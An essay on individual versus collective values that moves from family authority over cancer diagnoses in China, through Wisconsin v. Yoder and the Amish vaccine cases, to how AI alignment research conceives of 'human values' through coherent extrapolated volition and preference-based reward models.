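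This answer still makes the family's authority depend on the patient's consent, so it doesn't accommodate Fan's principle. A patient who has handed over a decision can take it back, but on Fan's view the family's authority never came from her. A son who believes he must shield his mother doesn't think her permission created the duty. But the practical case for Fan's principle becomes much weaker, because if the children are right that their mother would want them to decide, they lose very little by letting the doctor ask her.

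But the patient must be free to keep the decision herself. Li and colleagues found that hospitals usually asked patients to name a healthcare proxy on admission. In most cases, doctors then consulted the proxy instead of the patient, even if she was able to decide. Except in an emergency, surgical departments could refuse to admit a patient who would not sign the proxy form, so a patient who signed because she needed an operation did not freely give up the decision.

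### When the patient disagrees

Mrs K. M. has not handed any decisions over to her family, since she keeps asking to be told. Any principle that gives a group authority over its members needs a way to handle a member who dissents. Fan's answer seems to be that the family should keep talking until it agrees, but Mrs K. M. may die before it does. On Beauchamp and Childress's view, her oncologist should find out how much she wants to hear and whom she wants with her, and then tell her.

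Li and colleagues found that doctors in Tianjin and Beijing usually left patients and families to settle disagreements about treatment. If the family had asked a doctor not to inform the patient, the doctor would typically respond to her questions by sending her back to her relatives or changing the subject. Ko Kawagoe, a Tokyo doctor interviewed in The Japan Times' *Japan's take on the issue of diagnosis* (2005), likewise said that he ultimately respected families' wishes. When doctors do this, a patient who wants the truth depends on her relatives to allow it.

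One woman whom Li and colleagues interviewed had leukaemia, but her husband told her that she had "some problems" that infusions would cure. Her doctor recommended a bone marrow transplant during each course of treatment, and she refused every time because she didn't think she was ill enough to need it. More than a year after the diagnosis, she became suspicious, discovered the truth and accepted the transplant. She had been free to refuse treatment, but because her husband controlled what she knew, her refusals were neither an informed choice nor what her family wanted for her.

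Zhai (2025) describes a Chinese patient, M, whose wishes about treatment were ignored, and considers this an indirect cause of her death. Zhai also points out that close relatives do not always decide with the patient's interests in mind. For instance, they may need to save money for the children. A patient who knows this might agree with them, but she cannot agree if nobody has told her.

Twelve of the 13 patients in Li and colleagues' study described fear, shock, anger or similar feelings when they heard the bad news, though eight said they later came to accept their situation. These patients had recovered enough to be interviewed, so they may have coped better than most. But concealment also hurt patients. One woman shouted at her husband when she found out he had lied, and others felt abandoned when nobody would answer their questions.

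### Relational autonomy

Feminist philosophers developed a middle position called relational autonomy. In their 2000 collection of that name, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar criticised the idea that an autonomous person needs nobody else. People learn to make decisions from those who bring them up, and they often work out what they want by talking to people they trust. Relationships can also destroy autonomy, as when a wife has learned over forty years that her opinion will make no difference.

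On this view, a doctor should let the relatives take part but not speak for the patient. The doctor asks her whom she wants present, helps the family talk openly, and finds time alone with her in case she is afraid to contradict them. *對自主的再思考*, a Taiwanese essay whose title means "Rethinking Autonomy", recommends a relational approach because contrasting self-determination with family-determination encourages people to think that one side must win. The essay, written by a member of a hospital ethics committee, also warns that family-determination may put patients under the power of the family patriarch.

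Taiwan's Patient Right to Autonomy Act, in force since 2019, comes close to this position. Anyone who wants to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance must first attend a consultation, normally with at least one close relative, but the patient makes the decision. According to *On Taiwan Patient Right to Autonomy Act*, the law is meant to secure patients' autonomy and their right to a good death, and to improve relations between doctors and patients.

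Relational autonomy helps more with how the patient, family and doctor should discuss a decision than with what to do if they still disagree. If the woman still wants the truth and her children still object, most defenders of relational autonomy would side with her. The position also creates a difficulty, because a dutiful mother may sincerely want her son to decide, and a doctor who has read about oppressive families may not believe her.

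### Article 1219 of China's Civil Code

Chinese law generally leaves the decision to the patient but sometimes lets close relatives decide instead. Article 1219 of the *Civil Code of China* (2020), in China Justice Observer's English text, requires medical staff to explain the illness and its treatment to the patient. Before surgery or a special examination or treatment, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's express consent. If it is "impossible or inappropriate" to do so, they must explain matters to close relatives and obtain their consent instead. The hospital is liable if the patient suffers damage because staff neglected these duties.

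"Impossible" is easy enough to apply when, for example, a patient is unconscious. "Inappropriate" must then cover some patients who could understand the news, presumably those whom it might harm, but the article does not define the word. It also does not require a doctor to find out whether the patient wants to know, or provide for disagreement among relatives. If a family's fear that the news will upset their mother makes it inappropriate to tell her, the exception could cover nearly every serious cancer. A narrower reading would protect her much better by requiring the doctor to have evidence that the news would cause her grave harm.

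The article has been in force since January 2021, but doctors still tend to defer to the family. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, in which 70.5 per cent supported telling patients directly, but 72.1 per cent left the decision to the family in practice. In their own interviews, from 2024 and 2025, relatives said doctors had urged them to be open, sometimes citing the patient's right to know, but had generally respected the family's choice. Doctors have more reason to fear a dispute with angry relatives than a lawsuit from a patient who never learns she had cancer.

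## Amish schooling: a community's survival against a child's choices

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. It is the best-known legal case about the conflict between a community's survival and a child's choices. A child of that age is still working out what she wants, whereas a cancer patient has usually had decades to do so before her relatives start deciding for her. The people who choose the child's schooling also influence what she will come to want, and if she belongs to a small religious community, its future may depend on how she turns out.

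### Why three fathers refused

Wisconsin required parents to send children between 7 and 16 to a public or private school. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, of Green County, stopped sending their children after eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15, and Vernon Yutzy was 14. Yoder and Miller belonged to the Old Order Amish, who trace their history to the Swiss Anabaptists of the sixteenth century, and Yutzy belonged to a related church. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each.

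Before the trial, their lawyer had proposed a compromise that Pennsylvania already used. Amish teenagers there spent three hours a week with an Amish teacher, did farm and household work under their parents' supervision, and kept a journal. Wisconsin's school superintendent refused because this was not "substantially equivalent" to what local schools offered.

The Amish believe that salvation requires life in a church community apart from the world. They accepted eight years of school because children need to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it encouraged competition, personal distinction and worldly success. It also took teenagers away from home while they were learning adult work and preparing for baptism, when they would promise to follow the church's rules. The fathers believed that sending their children to high school would endanger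 the children's salvation and their own.

Much of the evidence concerned the community. John Hostetler, a scholar who had grown up Amish and left, testified that compulsory high school could do Amish children great psychological harm and would ultimately destroy the Old Order community in the United States. Donald Erickson, an education expert, called learning by doing on Amish farms an "ideal" preparation for Amish adulthood. Wisconsin did not contradict either man. The Amish won their exemption. They now number more than 400,000, and most of their children join the church. The exemption has evidently not stopped the community from growing, but Hostetler's prediction remains untested because the Amish never had to live without one.

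### What two more years of school would add

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court, began with the burden on the parents. The law threatened to punish them unless they did something their religion forbade, and he thought it would force the Amish to abandon their beliefs or move somewhere more tolerant. Wisconsin could justify that burden only with an interest "of the highest order" that it could not serve in another way.

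Wisconsin argued that people need education to take part in a democracy and to support themselves. Burger agreed, but questioned what ninth and tenth grade would add for Amish children. The Amish had supported themselves in America for more than 200 years. In Green County, none of them was unemployed, and none was known to have committed a crime or taken public assistance. He concluded that the state needed much more specific evidence that an exemption would do harm.

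The state's best argument concerned children who would later leave the Amish with only eight years of school. Burger called this "highly speculative" and said there was no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members. His treatment of these children is the weakest part of the opinion. Justice Byron White, who voted with him, pointed to evidence in the same record that many young people left. Burger also asked only whether those who left would become burdens on society. A woman who wanted to be a doctor but cleans motel rooms can support herself and may still have a complaint about her schooling. White took that complaint more seriously, noting that some Amish children might want to become physicists or ballet dancers. He found the case close, but sided with the parents because the dispute was over only two years of school and nobody had shown that the children could not learn academic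 skills later.

Burger also wrote that the Amish way of life was not "merely a matter of personal preference". Critics of "human values" complain that communities' priorities are usually treated as mere preferences. But Burger made this distinction because the Amish way of life was religious. If the Amish had rejected modern society for philosophical reasons, as the writer Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, they would have lost the case. A secular farming commune that was just as industrious, and whose survival was just as threatened, would therefore still have had to send its teenagers to high school.

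### The children whom nobody asked

Frieda Yoder, the only one of the three children to testify, told the county court that her religion was her only reason for leaving school. Justice William Douglas therefore agreed that her father should win, but he dissented in the other two fathers' cases because nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views. A child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, Douglas wrote, and would have to break with Amish tradition to do it. He wanted new hearings, and noted that a 1968 survey had found only 256 school-age Amish children in the state.

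The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, so the case was about the parents' rights. The state had never argued that the fathers were keeping unwilling children at home. It claimed the power to send Frieda to high school whatever she wanted, so its position, like the majority's, did not depend on the children's wishes. Burger left open what should happen if a child asked to attend.

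*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats the case as showing what happens to a 15-year-old who is denied the right to decide on her education. This goes beyond the evidence, because Barbara may have wanted to leave school as much as Frieda did. Douglas objected that the judges had no way of knowing whether she did.

Asking the children would not have solved everything. A girl whose answer may convict her father is under heavy pressure to give the one that protects him. Even an honest answer depends on what she knows. The leukaemia patient in China refused a transplant because she did not know how ill she was, and a child who has never been inside a high school may refuse to attend one with little idea of what it offers.

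### Parents with a right, and a community with an interest

The child, the parents and the community all had something at stake in *Yoder*, but the U.S. Supreme Court enforced only the parents' right to practise their religion. The church was not a party to the case. Hostetler's testimony about the church's survival mattered because it showed how severely the law burdened the parents' faith. The Court thus protected a group's interest through an individual right, whereas the Ogiek won land rights in Kenya as a people.

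If Jonas Yoder had changed his mind and enrolled Frieda, the church could have censured him, but his right to direct her upbringing would have protected his decision. The community would still have lost a young member. A right held by the community might have let it keep her at home against his wishes. *Yoder* therefore serves the community well as long as parents agree with the community. The child is in the weakest position because she may need to oppose the people who speak for her.

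### Sandel and MacIntyre on the unattached self

Liberals generally want the state to protect each person's ability to choose a way of life and to change it later. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would accept if they did not know their own religion, talents or social position. Michael Sandel objected in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that this approach assumes an "unencumbered self", which exists before its attachments and chooses among them. He argued that people often find their deepest loyalties already in place, and could not give them up without becoming somebody different. Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar criticism in *After Virtue* (1981), arguing that everyone starts life as somebody's child and a member of particular communities, and inherits debts and duties from them.

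Frieda's testimony is consistent with this view, since she did not say that she had compared farming with chemistry and preferred farming. Sandel later argued that religious liberty should protect people who believe they are bound by a duty, and that treating faith as a choice misdescribes it. His view supports the exemption for a girl like Frieda, and MacIntyre's supports taking her duties to the church seriously even though she never agreed to them. Both views also give a reason to doubt that high school would have been neutral, because four years of grades, sports and talk about careers also shape a person.

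But explaining how people come to have loyalties does not settle who should decide whether a child goes on to ninth grade. An Amish girl who longs to study physics is as much a product of her community as Frieda. MacIntyre himself accepted that people can rebel against the identity they inherit. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka replied to the communitarians that liberals need only hold that people can question any particular attachment and give it up if it no longer seems worth having, not that a self can exist without attachments. This is a good reply, and it bears on schooling because people need to know something about another way of life to question their own.

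Liberals disagree about how much acquaintance is needed. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls thought the state should make sure that children in religious groups that withdraw from the modern world learn their civil rights, including that leaving one's religion is not a crime. It should also make sure that they become able to support themselves. Eight years of school with some lessons on the constitution might be enough for both.

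### Feinberg's open future

Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a "liberal dilemma" of childrearing, which is that bringing up children seems to require shaping their values, but liberals are wary of imposing values on anyone. In an influential answer, "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children hold some rights in trust, which they cannot use yet but adults can violate in advance. A baby cannot walk down the street, but someone who cripples the baby has already taken away that freedom. In the same way, an education that prepares a girl for only one kind of life takes away choices she should have as an adult.

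Under Feinberg's principle, an Amish child should have more schooling than her parents want, unless the extra years would make no real difference to what she can do later. She need not leave the community, and may still choose farming and baptism for herself at twenty.

No upbringing keeps every future open. A child who spends hours on the violin has less time for gymnastics. Few outsiders manage to join the Amish, because they must learn a dialect, master manual skills and give up cars and television. The wider society offers many more options, but it doesn't offer everything the Amish have. A state that tries to give each child the largest number of options will therefore favour the majority's way of life.

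A more modest version of Feinberg's view, which requires only that a child be able to leave without ruin, avoids much of this problem. Snauwaert (2001) reports in *Wisconsin v. Yoder and the Relationship between Individual and Group Rights* that Bandman distinguishes a right to an open future from a right to self-development. The second right could matter even to a girl who never wants to leave. On the modest version, the main question is the factual one of whether someone with eight years of school can catch up at eighteen. Hostetler left the Amish and became a professor, but we can learn little from one success about how many others tried.

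### Restrictions on members and the freedom to leave

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka distinguished between protecting a group from outsiders and letting it restrict its own members. He generally supports external protections, such as a rule that stops outsiders from buying up a small people's land, but generally opposes internal restrictions, such as a rule that stops members from changing their religion.

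Kymlicka treats the *Yoder* exemption as an internal restriction because it protects the community largely by keeping teenagers away from influences that might lead them to leave. It can look like an external protection because it also shields a minority from laws the majority made. Kymlicka's principle favours the child who wants more school. But he hesitates to impose it by force, and he accepts that long-standing promises to sects such as the Amish carry some weight. Negotiating over what Amish teenagers learn, as Pennsylvania did, fits his view better than prosecuting their fathers.

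Chandran Kukathas would not have the state interfere with the family. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argued that people should be free to live together on terms that outsiders find illiberal, as long as members are free to leave. In his view, the group has no rights of its own and has authority only while its members accept it. The state should not try to make its culture more liberal.

The Amish meet Kukathas's condition that members be free to leave better than many groups do. They baptise people in late adolescence, and a young person who leaves before baptism can usually keep in touch with relatives. Someone who leaves afterwards may be shunned for life. People who leave can also lose everything they have worked for. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a case about the Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, the Supreme Court of Canada refused any share of a colony's property to members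 expelled for changing their religion. Kukathas accepts that people may lose a great deal by leaving but denies that this makes them unfree. The more serious gap in his position concerns children. A fourteen-year-old cannot leave home, and by the time she can, her parents have already decided how well prepared she will be to do so.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist from New Zealand, thought this gap was wider for girls. In "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997) and a later essay on the right to leave, she pointed out that the customs that groups most want to preserve often concern marriage, the home and the roles of the sexes. Girls in such groups tend to get less education, marry younger and learn to defer, so they may be the least able to leave even though they have the most reason to.

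Burger's opinion partly supports Okin's argument. He described the Amish teenager as preparing for life as a "farmer or housewife", and argued that people with Amish skills would easily find work elsewhere. That was more likely to be true of Vernon Yutzy, who could hire himself out as a farmhand, than of Barbara Miller. Okin's argument is a reason to ask girls separately what they want and to keep them in school long enough to be able to earn a living alone. Counting the women who leave would not be enough to test her argument, because if few leave, the rest may be content or may have nowhere to go.

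### Julia Martinez and the Santa Clara Pueblo

The freedom to leave does not help someone who wants to stay. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico with about 1,200 members on its reservation. In 1941 she married a Navajo man. Under a 1939 tribal rule, a man's children by an outsider became members, but a woman's did not. Her children grew up on the reservation and spoke its language, Tewa, but they could not vote in tribal elections, inherit her home, or claim a right to stay on the reservation after she died.

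She and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which required tribes to give everyone under their authority the equal protection of tribal laws. The trial judge ruled for the tribe. He accepted that children like Audrey were culturally Santa Claran, but thought that a court that overrode the tribe's membership decision would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court disagreed, partly because the tribe's membership rule was so recent.

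In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the tribe's victory without deciding whether the rule was fair. Justice Thurgood Marshall held that tribes, as governments older than the Constitution, are immune from such suits unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress had allowed federal courts to hear only cases about people a tribe had detained. Martinez had a right to equal protection, but she could enforce it only through the tribe's own institutions, which had already refused her.

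Here the group had legal standing, which the Amish church lacked in *Yoder*. The Pueblo could protect its interests without relying on a member's religious freedom, and it could use its power against a member. In Kymlicka's terms, immunity from federal courts was an external protection that allowed an internal restriction to stand. He thinks the restriction is unjust but doubts that a federal court, set up by the people who conquered the tribe, should remove it. Okin would ask who had defined the culture, since the rule excluded the children of women who married outside the tribe but not the children of men who did.

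*Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that the tribe eventually changed its policy after members voted overwhelmingly to do so. This shows that a group can reform itself without an order from outside, which supports Marshall's caution. But the change came more than seventy years after Martinez's wedding, and her children had grown old under the earlier rule.

### Storybooks in Maryland

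For decades many judges treated *Yoder* as a special case about the Amish. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Employment Division v. Smith* that religious believers must generally obey neutral laws that apply to everyone, which made *Yoder* look like an isolated exception. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court gave *Yoder* a much wider reach.

The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. It let parents withdraw their children from these lessons at first, then stopped, saying that too many had asked. Parents of several faiths sued. The Court voted six to three to order the board to notify the parents in advance and excuse their children while the case continued. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that *Yoder* contains a general principle that the state needs an exceptionally strong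 justification for a law that substantially interferes with a child's religious development, as the Wisconsin law did, even if the law applies to everybody.

In *Mahmoud*, the parents did not have to show that a separate community would collapse. Burger had relied on three centuries of Amish history and doubted that many other groups could match it, but Alito read that remark as applying only to a demand to leave school altogether. A Catholic couple with two daughters can now use a precedent that the Amish won partly with evidence about their survival as a people. The ruling strengthens parents' legal position, whatever community they belong to, but leaves open Douglas's question about when a child is old enough to be heard.

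### Vaccines in Amish schools

New York abolished its religious exemption from school vaccination in June 2019, during the worst American measles outbreak in more than 25 years, but kept its medical exemption. In 2022 the state fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The schools and several parents sued, arguing that their faith forbids vaccines and that teaching each child at home could not replace school, because learning in a group is a vital part of a child's spiritual development.

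The Amish lost their challenge to a vaccine requirement twice in the lower courts, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision and told the judges to reconsider it in light of *Mahmoud*. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, the Court had never before overturned a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate that lacked religious exemptions. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), issued on 30 June, the Second Circuit again ruled against the Amish. The judges held that a vaccine requirement may be a serious burden, but of a different kind from the one in *Yoder*. They reasoned that it reduces the spread of disease and does not determine what children learn, expose them to teaching that contradicts their parents' faith or make them affirm anything. The judges also rejected the argument that Amish isolation makes an exemption safe, because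 nearly all the pupils in these schools are unvaccinated, and measles and whooping cough have spread in Amish communities.

The distinction is sound as far as other people's health is concerned, because Frieda Yoder's absence from high school put nobody at risk of infection. It is less convincing as an account of what the Amish stand to lose. If the fines close their schools, as the Amish predict, the damage to the community could be as great as anything Hostetler foresaw. The Second Circuit looked at how the law affects a child's religious instruction, and under that test the community's survival hardly matters.

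The child's own interest also counts against letting parents refuse vaccination. Feldman (2021), in *Vaccination and the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, uses Feinberg's theory to argue that children may have a right to be vaccinated. This case is easier than schooling, because vaccination can prevent a girl's death from measles and still leave her free to become a devout Amish farmer. But parents who regard the injection as a sin will not accept that it leaves her religious life intact.

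By October 2026 the Amish had gone back to the Supreme Court (Observer Today, *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court*, 2026; Wooten, *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case*, 2026). On 3 December the Court refused an emergency request from James Childs, a Christian father in Maine who wanted a religious exemption for his son. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted it. The refusal is a bad sign for the Amish but does not decide their case. Childs is now paying for remote lessons for one boy, whereas the Amish say they stand to lose the schools where they bring up their children together.

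## "Human values" in AI alignment research

Many researchers in AI alignment want machines to act on the values of people in general, so they need a way to find out what those values are. Two of their best-known approaches have very little in common. One is a thought experiment from 2004 about what humanity would want if it were wiser. The other is a training method in which people choose between pairs of answers. Companies have used this method to build most of the well-known chatbots.

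### What people would want if they had "grown up farther together"

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, asked what engineers should have a superintelligent machine do if they could make it do anything. He did not want them to program in their own moral principles, because they would be imposing those principles on everybody and would probably get some of them wrong. He started with an example in which a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

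The machine would treat humankind as a sensible friend treats Fred. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky explained the last condition by saying the machine should not predict who someone would become if they made every decision "alone in a padded cell". People influence one another, and he wanted the prediction to include the influences that make them kinder.

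The critics' picture of an isolated individual doesn't fit this proposal. But the result depends a good deal on whom people grow up with. If the eldest daughter spends the imagined years with her family and village, she may become more attached to the Sunday meal and the village dialect. If she spends them with all of humanity, as Yudkowsky had in mind, nearly everyone she meets will know nothing of either. Communities that depend on keeping some distance from the world, as the Amish do, might not survive the extrapolation even if nobody wanted to dissolve them. The condition about the people we wish we were could likewise move the daughter towards staying or going, depending on whether she wishes she were more devoted or felt less guilty.

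Under this scheme, the machine models people's minds instead of surveying them. In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky includes every living human being with equal weight, even young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. He leaves out the dead because the living are a simple group to agree on and can still decide to give the dead a say. This excludes ancestors whom some families regard as members, although the wishes of descendants who honour them would still count. The scheme treats individuals as the holders of values, since no family, church or people has a share of its own.

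The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's example, it should stop another machine from turning people into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want, but leave pizza toppings to them, since they might never agree on the best one. The strength and clarity of preferences would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a mild and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. That would help the last speakers of a language, who care intensely about something to which most people are indifferent. But they would prevail because each of them cares, not because the language has a claim of its own. They also could not rely on prevailing, as Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish majority might vote to disregard everyone else.

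Yudkowsky also considered carrying out each person's extrapolated wishes separately, but rejected this as a starting point because people could not reverse it. People deciding collectively can hand control to individuals, but if the machine starts with separate individuals, nobody has the power to change the rules by which they affect one another. He thought the idea also failed for babies. A six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult, and that direction comes only from its genes and its parents, so a machine that followed the baby's own volition might turn it into something else. He feared that without other people's wishes the child would have no human future, whereas Joel Feinberg's concern was that parents would close off a child's future.

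He did not recommend that people treat one another this way. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, though he noted that society makes exceptions for parents and children. A son who hides his mother's cancer from her because he is sure she would want him to is extrapolating her volition without letting her hear the argument.

Nobody has built such a machine, and Yudkowsky came to regard the idea as far too difficult for a first attempt.

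### Learning from choices between two answers

Paul Christiano and colleagues published the more practical method in 2017. They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. To train a chatbot this way, developers have it write two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. They use thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer raters will pick by giving each one a score. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

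A simple formula usually links the scores to the choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad. Answer A encourages her to follow her ambitions, and answer B asks her to think about what her parents need. If 70 of 100 raters pick A, the reward model will score A about 0.85 points higher than B, because the natural logarithm of 70/30 is about 0.85. A chatbot that only maximised its score would give answer A every time, although 30 raters preferred B. Developers soften this effect by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

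The raters answer one at a time, and they are usually strangers to the family in question. This doesn't necessarily favour the individual, because a rater who believes in filial duty can pick B. But the method doesn't record how much each rater cares. If 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 find it appalling, A still wins, whereas in Yudkowsky's scheme the 40 might win. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when raters differ in ways the reward model cannot detect, the model ranks answers by how often each one beats the alternatives, which can differ from ranking them by how much good they do.

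Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact*, study how the losses from pooling everyone's choices arise between participants or between groups. Such an analysis might show, for instance, that raters without dependent relatives were shaping the advice that people with ageing parents receive, but it would still represent a family only as several related raters.

### What 94 papers meant by "values"

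In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what alignment researchers mean by "human values". They began with four influential papers, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central subject. Two co-authors read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

| What the papers did | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed on this question |
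|---|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Named no particular group whose values to follow | 91% | 80.1% |
| Took an individual, not a collective, approach | "most" | 60.8% |

The last row, which appears to directly support the charge that "human values" favour the individual, is the least reliable result in the study. Two people who each labelled 72 per cent of the papers "individual" at random would agree about 60 per cent of the time. To account for such chance agreement, researchers use a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the individual or collective question, kappa was 0.028, the lowest of the fifteen values that Smart and colleagues report. Another statistic, which takes all the annotators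 together, was better but still poor, at 0.286. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, yet the figures they list for the separate questions average about 70 per cent.

The wording of the question may explain much of the disagreement. The question was whether values are "observed, measured, or determined" from individual interactions or arise over communities and cultures. A researcher can collect answers from one person at a time and also believe, as Alexey Turchin does, that people's values come from society. One annotator could reasonably label that researcher's paper individual and another collective.

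The finding about preferences is firmer, because the annotators mostly agreed on it. But three of the four papers the search started from are about learning from human feedback, so the sample was bound to lean towards preferences. Smart and colleagues also infer too much from the finding. They argue that anyone who trains a system on preferences is committed to believing, among other things, that values are individual, rational and unchanging. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another, and a person can rank her mother's comfort above her own career. Smart and colleagues also call Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory individualistic, although half of his ten values mainly concern other people.

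Their figures reveal a more serious problem with whose preferences these are. Only 29 of the 94 papers stated how many raters took part, and the number was usually below 100. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that their procedure aligned a model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers. In many of the later papers, a language model does the comparing, so the researchers ask no people. These studies leave out the family as a body, but they also leave out nearly everyone else.

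In one of the 94 papers, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements that small groups of four or five people with different opinions could accept. Even so, the model predicted how much each member would approve of a statement and then combined the predictions.

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) makes the anthropologist's version of the complaint. It argues that AI datasets treat a person as a self-contained unit and a community as a mere collection of such units, whereas in most human societies people have become persons through their relationships, as the ubuntu tradition holds. Its main evidence is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that sorted people into 2,833 categories, many of them insults. Labelling a picture of a young man drinking beer "alcoholic" does leave out all his relationships, but the categories of an image collection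 reveal little about how a chatbot's developers weigh a daughter against her parents. The article's discussion of gifts is more relevant. Drawing on the French sociologist Marcel Mauss, it explains that repaying a gift at once turns it into a transaction, because the delay is part of what binds the two people. Raters who compare two chatbot answers in a minute or so don't see how a relationship has developed over time.

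### A family sum

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the usual view that a machine serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as it can. A small example shows one difficulty with this view, which arises when the people care about one another.

Suppose that staying at home scores 0 for everyone. If the daughter moves abroad, she gains 6 points and each of her two parents loses 2. The first column below counts only each person's own gain or loss. In the second, the daughter also feels both parents' losses as fully as her own, so her score is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. In the third, all three feel one another's gains and losses as fully as their own.

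| Score if she goes | Own stakes only | Daughter also counts her parents | Everyone counts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | +6 | +2 | +2 |
| First parent | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Second parent | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Sum | +2 | −2 | +6 |

If the daughter cares only about her own gains and losses, the total across her and her parents favours her leaving for the job. If she also gives her parents' losses full weight, the total favours staying, because those losses are counted twice, once in her parents' scores and once in hers. Her concern for her parents therefore tips the result against what she herself prefers, since leaving still scores +2 for her and staying scores 0.

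If the parents share their daughter's gain as fully as she shares their losses, every stake counts three times and the sum is three times what it was at the start, so the reversal disappears. It therefore comes from one-sided devotion.

Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) note that modelling one decision-maker who cares about what happens to others is straightforward, but modelling several people who care about one another is much less so. If the mother is happy partly because her daughter is happy, and the daughter partly because her mother is, neither score can be calculated before the other. Suppose that each of the three adds to his or her own stakes a quarter of the other two's total scores, including the part that comes from caring. The equations then have a solution, and the sum is +4, but if each adds half, there is no solution. People do love their families that much, so the problem is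 in the scoring method.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued in the 1970s for leaving such concerns out. He separated people's preferences about their own lives from their "external" preferences about what others should have, and thought that counting the external ones gave some people's interests extra weight. He was mainly worried about prejudice, since a racist's wish that others have less would also count, but his argument applies equally to wishes that come from love. If the machine followed his argument, it would use the first column, and the daughter would go.

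Leaving her concern out also misdescribes what she wants, and for a very unselfish person it would leave almost nothing to count. It is also hard to separate her own stakes from her concern for others when they share a good. The daughter will miss the Sunday meal herself, and that loss is her own. She will also be sad that her mother misses it, which is concern for somebody else. She could hardly tell the two feelings apart, let alone score them separately. The most defensible course is probably to treat her concern as evidence of how much her parents stand to lose, and as a reason she may act on, without adding it to the total as a further loss. The decision then remains hers, which the table does not capture.

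A critic who thinks the family matters in itself would want a fourth row. If the family itself lost 3 points, the first column would total −1 and she would stay. A normative individualist would suspect that this row counts the members' losses a second time.

Adding is also only one way to combine preferences. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares the sum with a rule that multiplies each person's gain over what they would have without an agreement, and reports that people strongly preferred the compromises produced by multiplying. Under this rule, nobody has to accept a loss, so the parents could block the move. But suppose the daughter sends home part of her wages, which takes 3 points from her and gives 3 to each parent. She then gains 3 and each parent gains 1, so the product is 3, compared with 0 if she stays, and the rule favours the move.

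Many migrant families do something close to this. But the rule's result depends heavily on the starting point. If the daughter already lives abroad and her parents want her back, she is the one who can refuse. Much of the quarrel in a real family is over which starting point applies, that is, whether leaving takes something from the parents or staying gives them something.

### Jessica Taylor's case for starting from individuals

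Jessica Taylor, who has worked as an alignment researcher, defends the field's habit of starting from individuals. She imagines aliens trying to discover what humans value by studying either individual people or collective products such as legal codes, religious laws and the technical rules of the internet. She thinks they would lose much less by looking at individuals. For example, the internet's rules require two computers making contact to send messages in a fixed order. People adopted that order so that machines could communicate, not because anyone cherishes it. In her view, collective values generally serve to let different people cooperate, and they can leave out most of what those people care about because each person will pursue it anyway.

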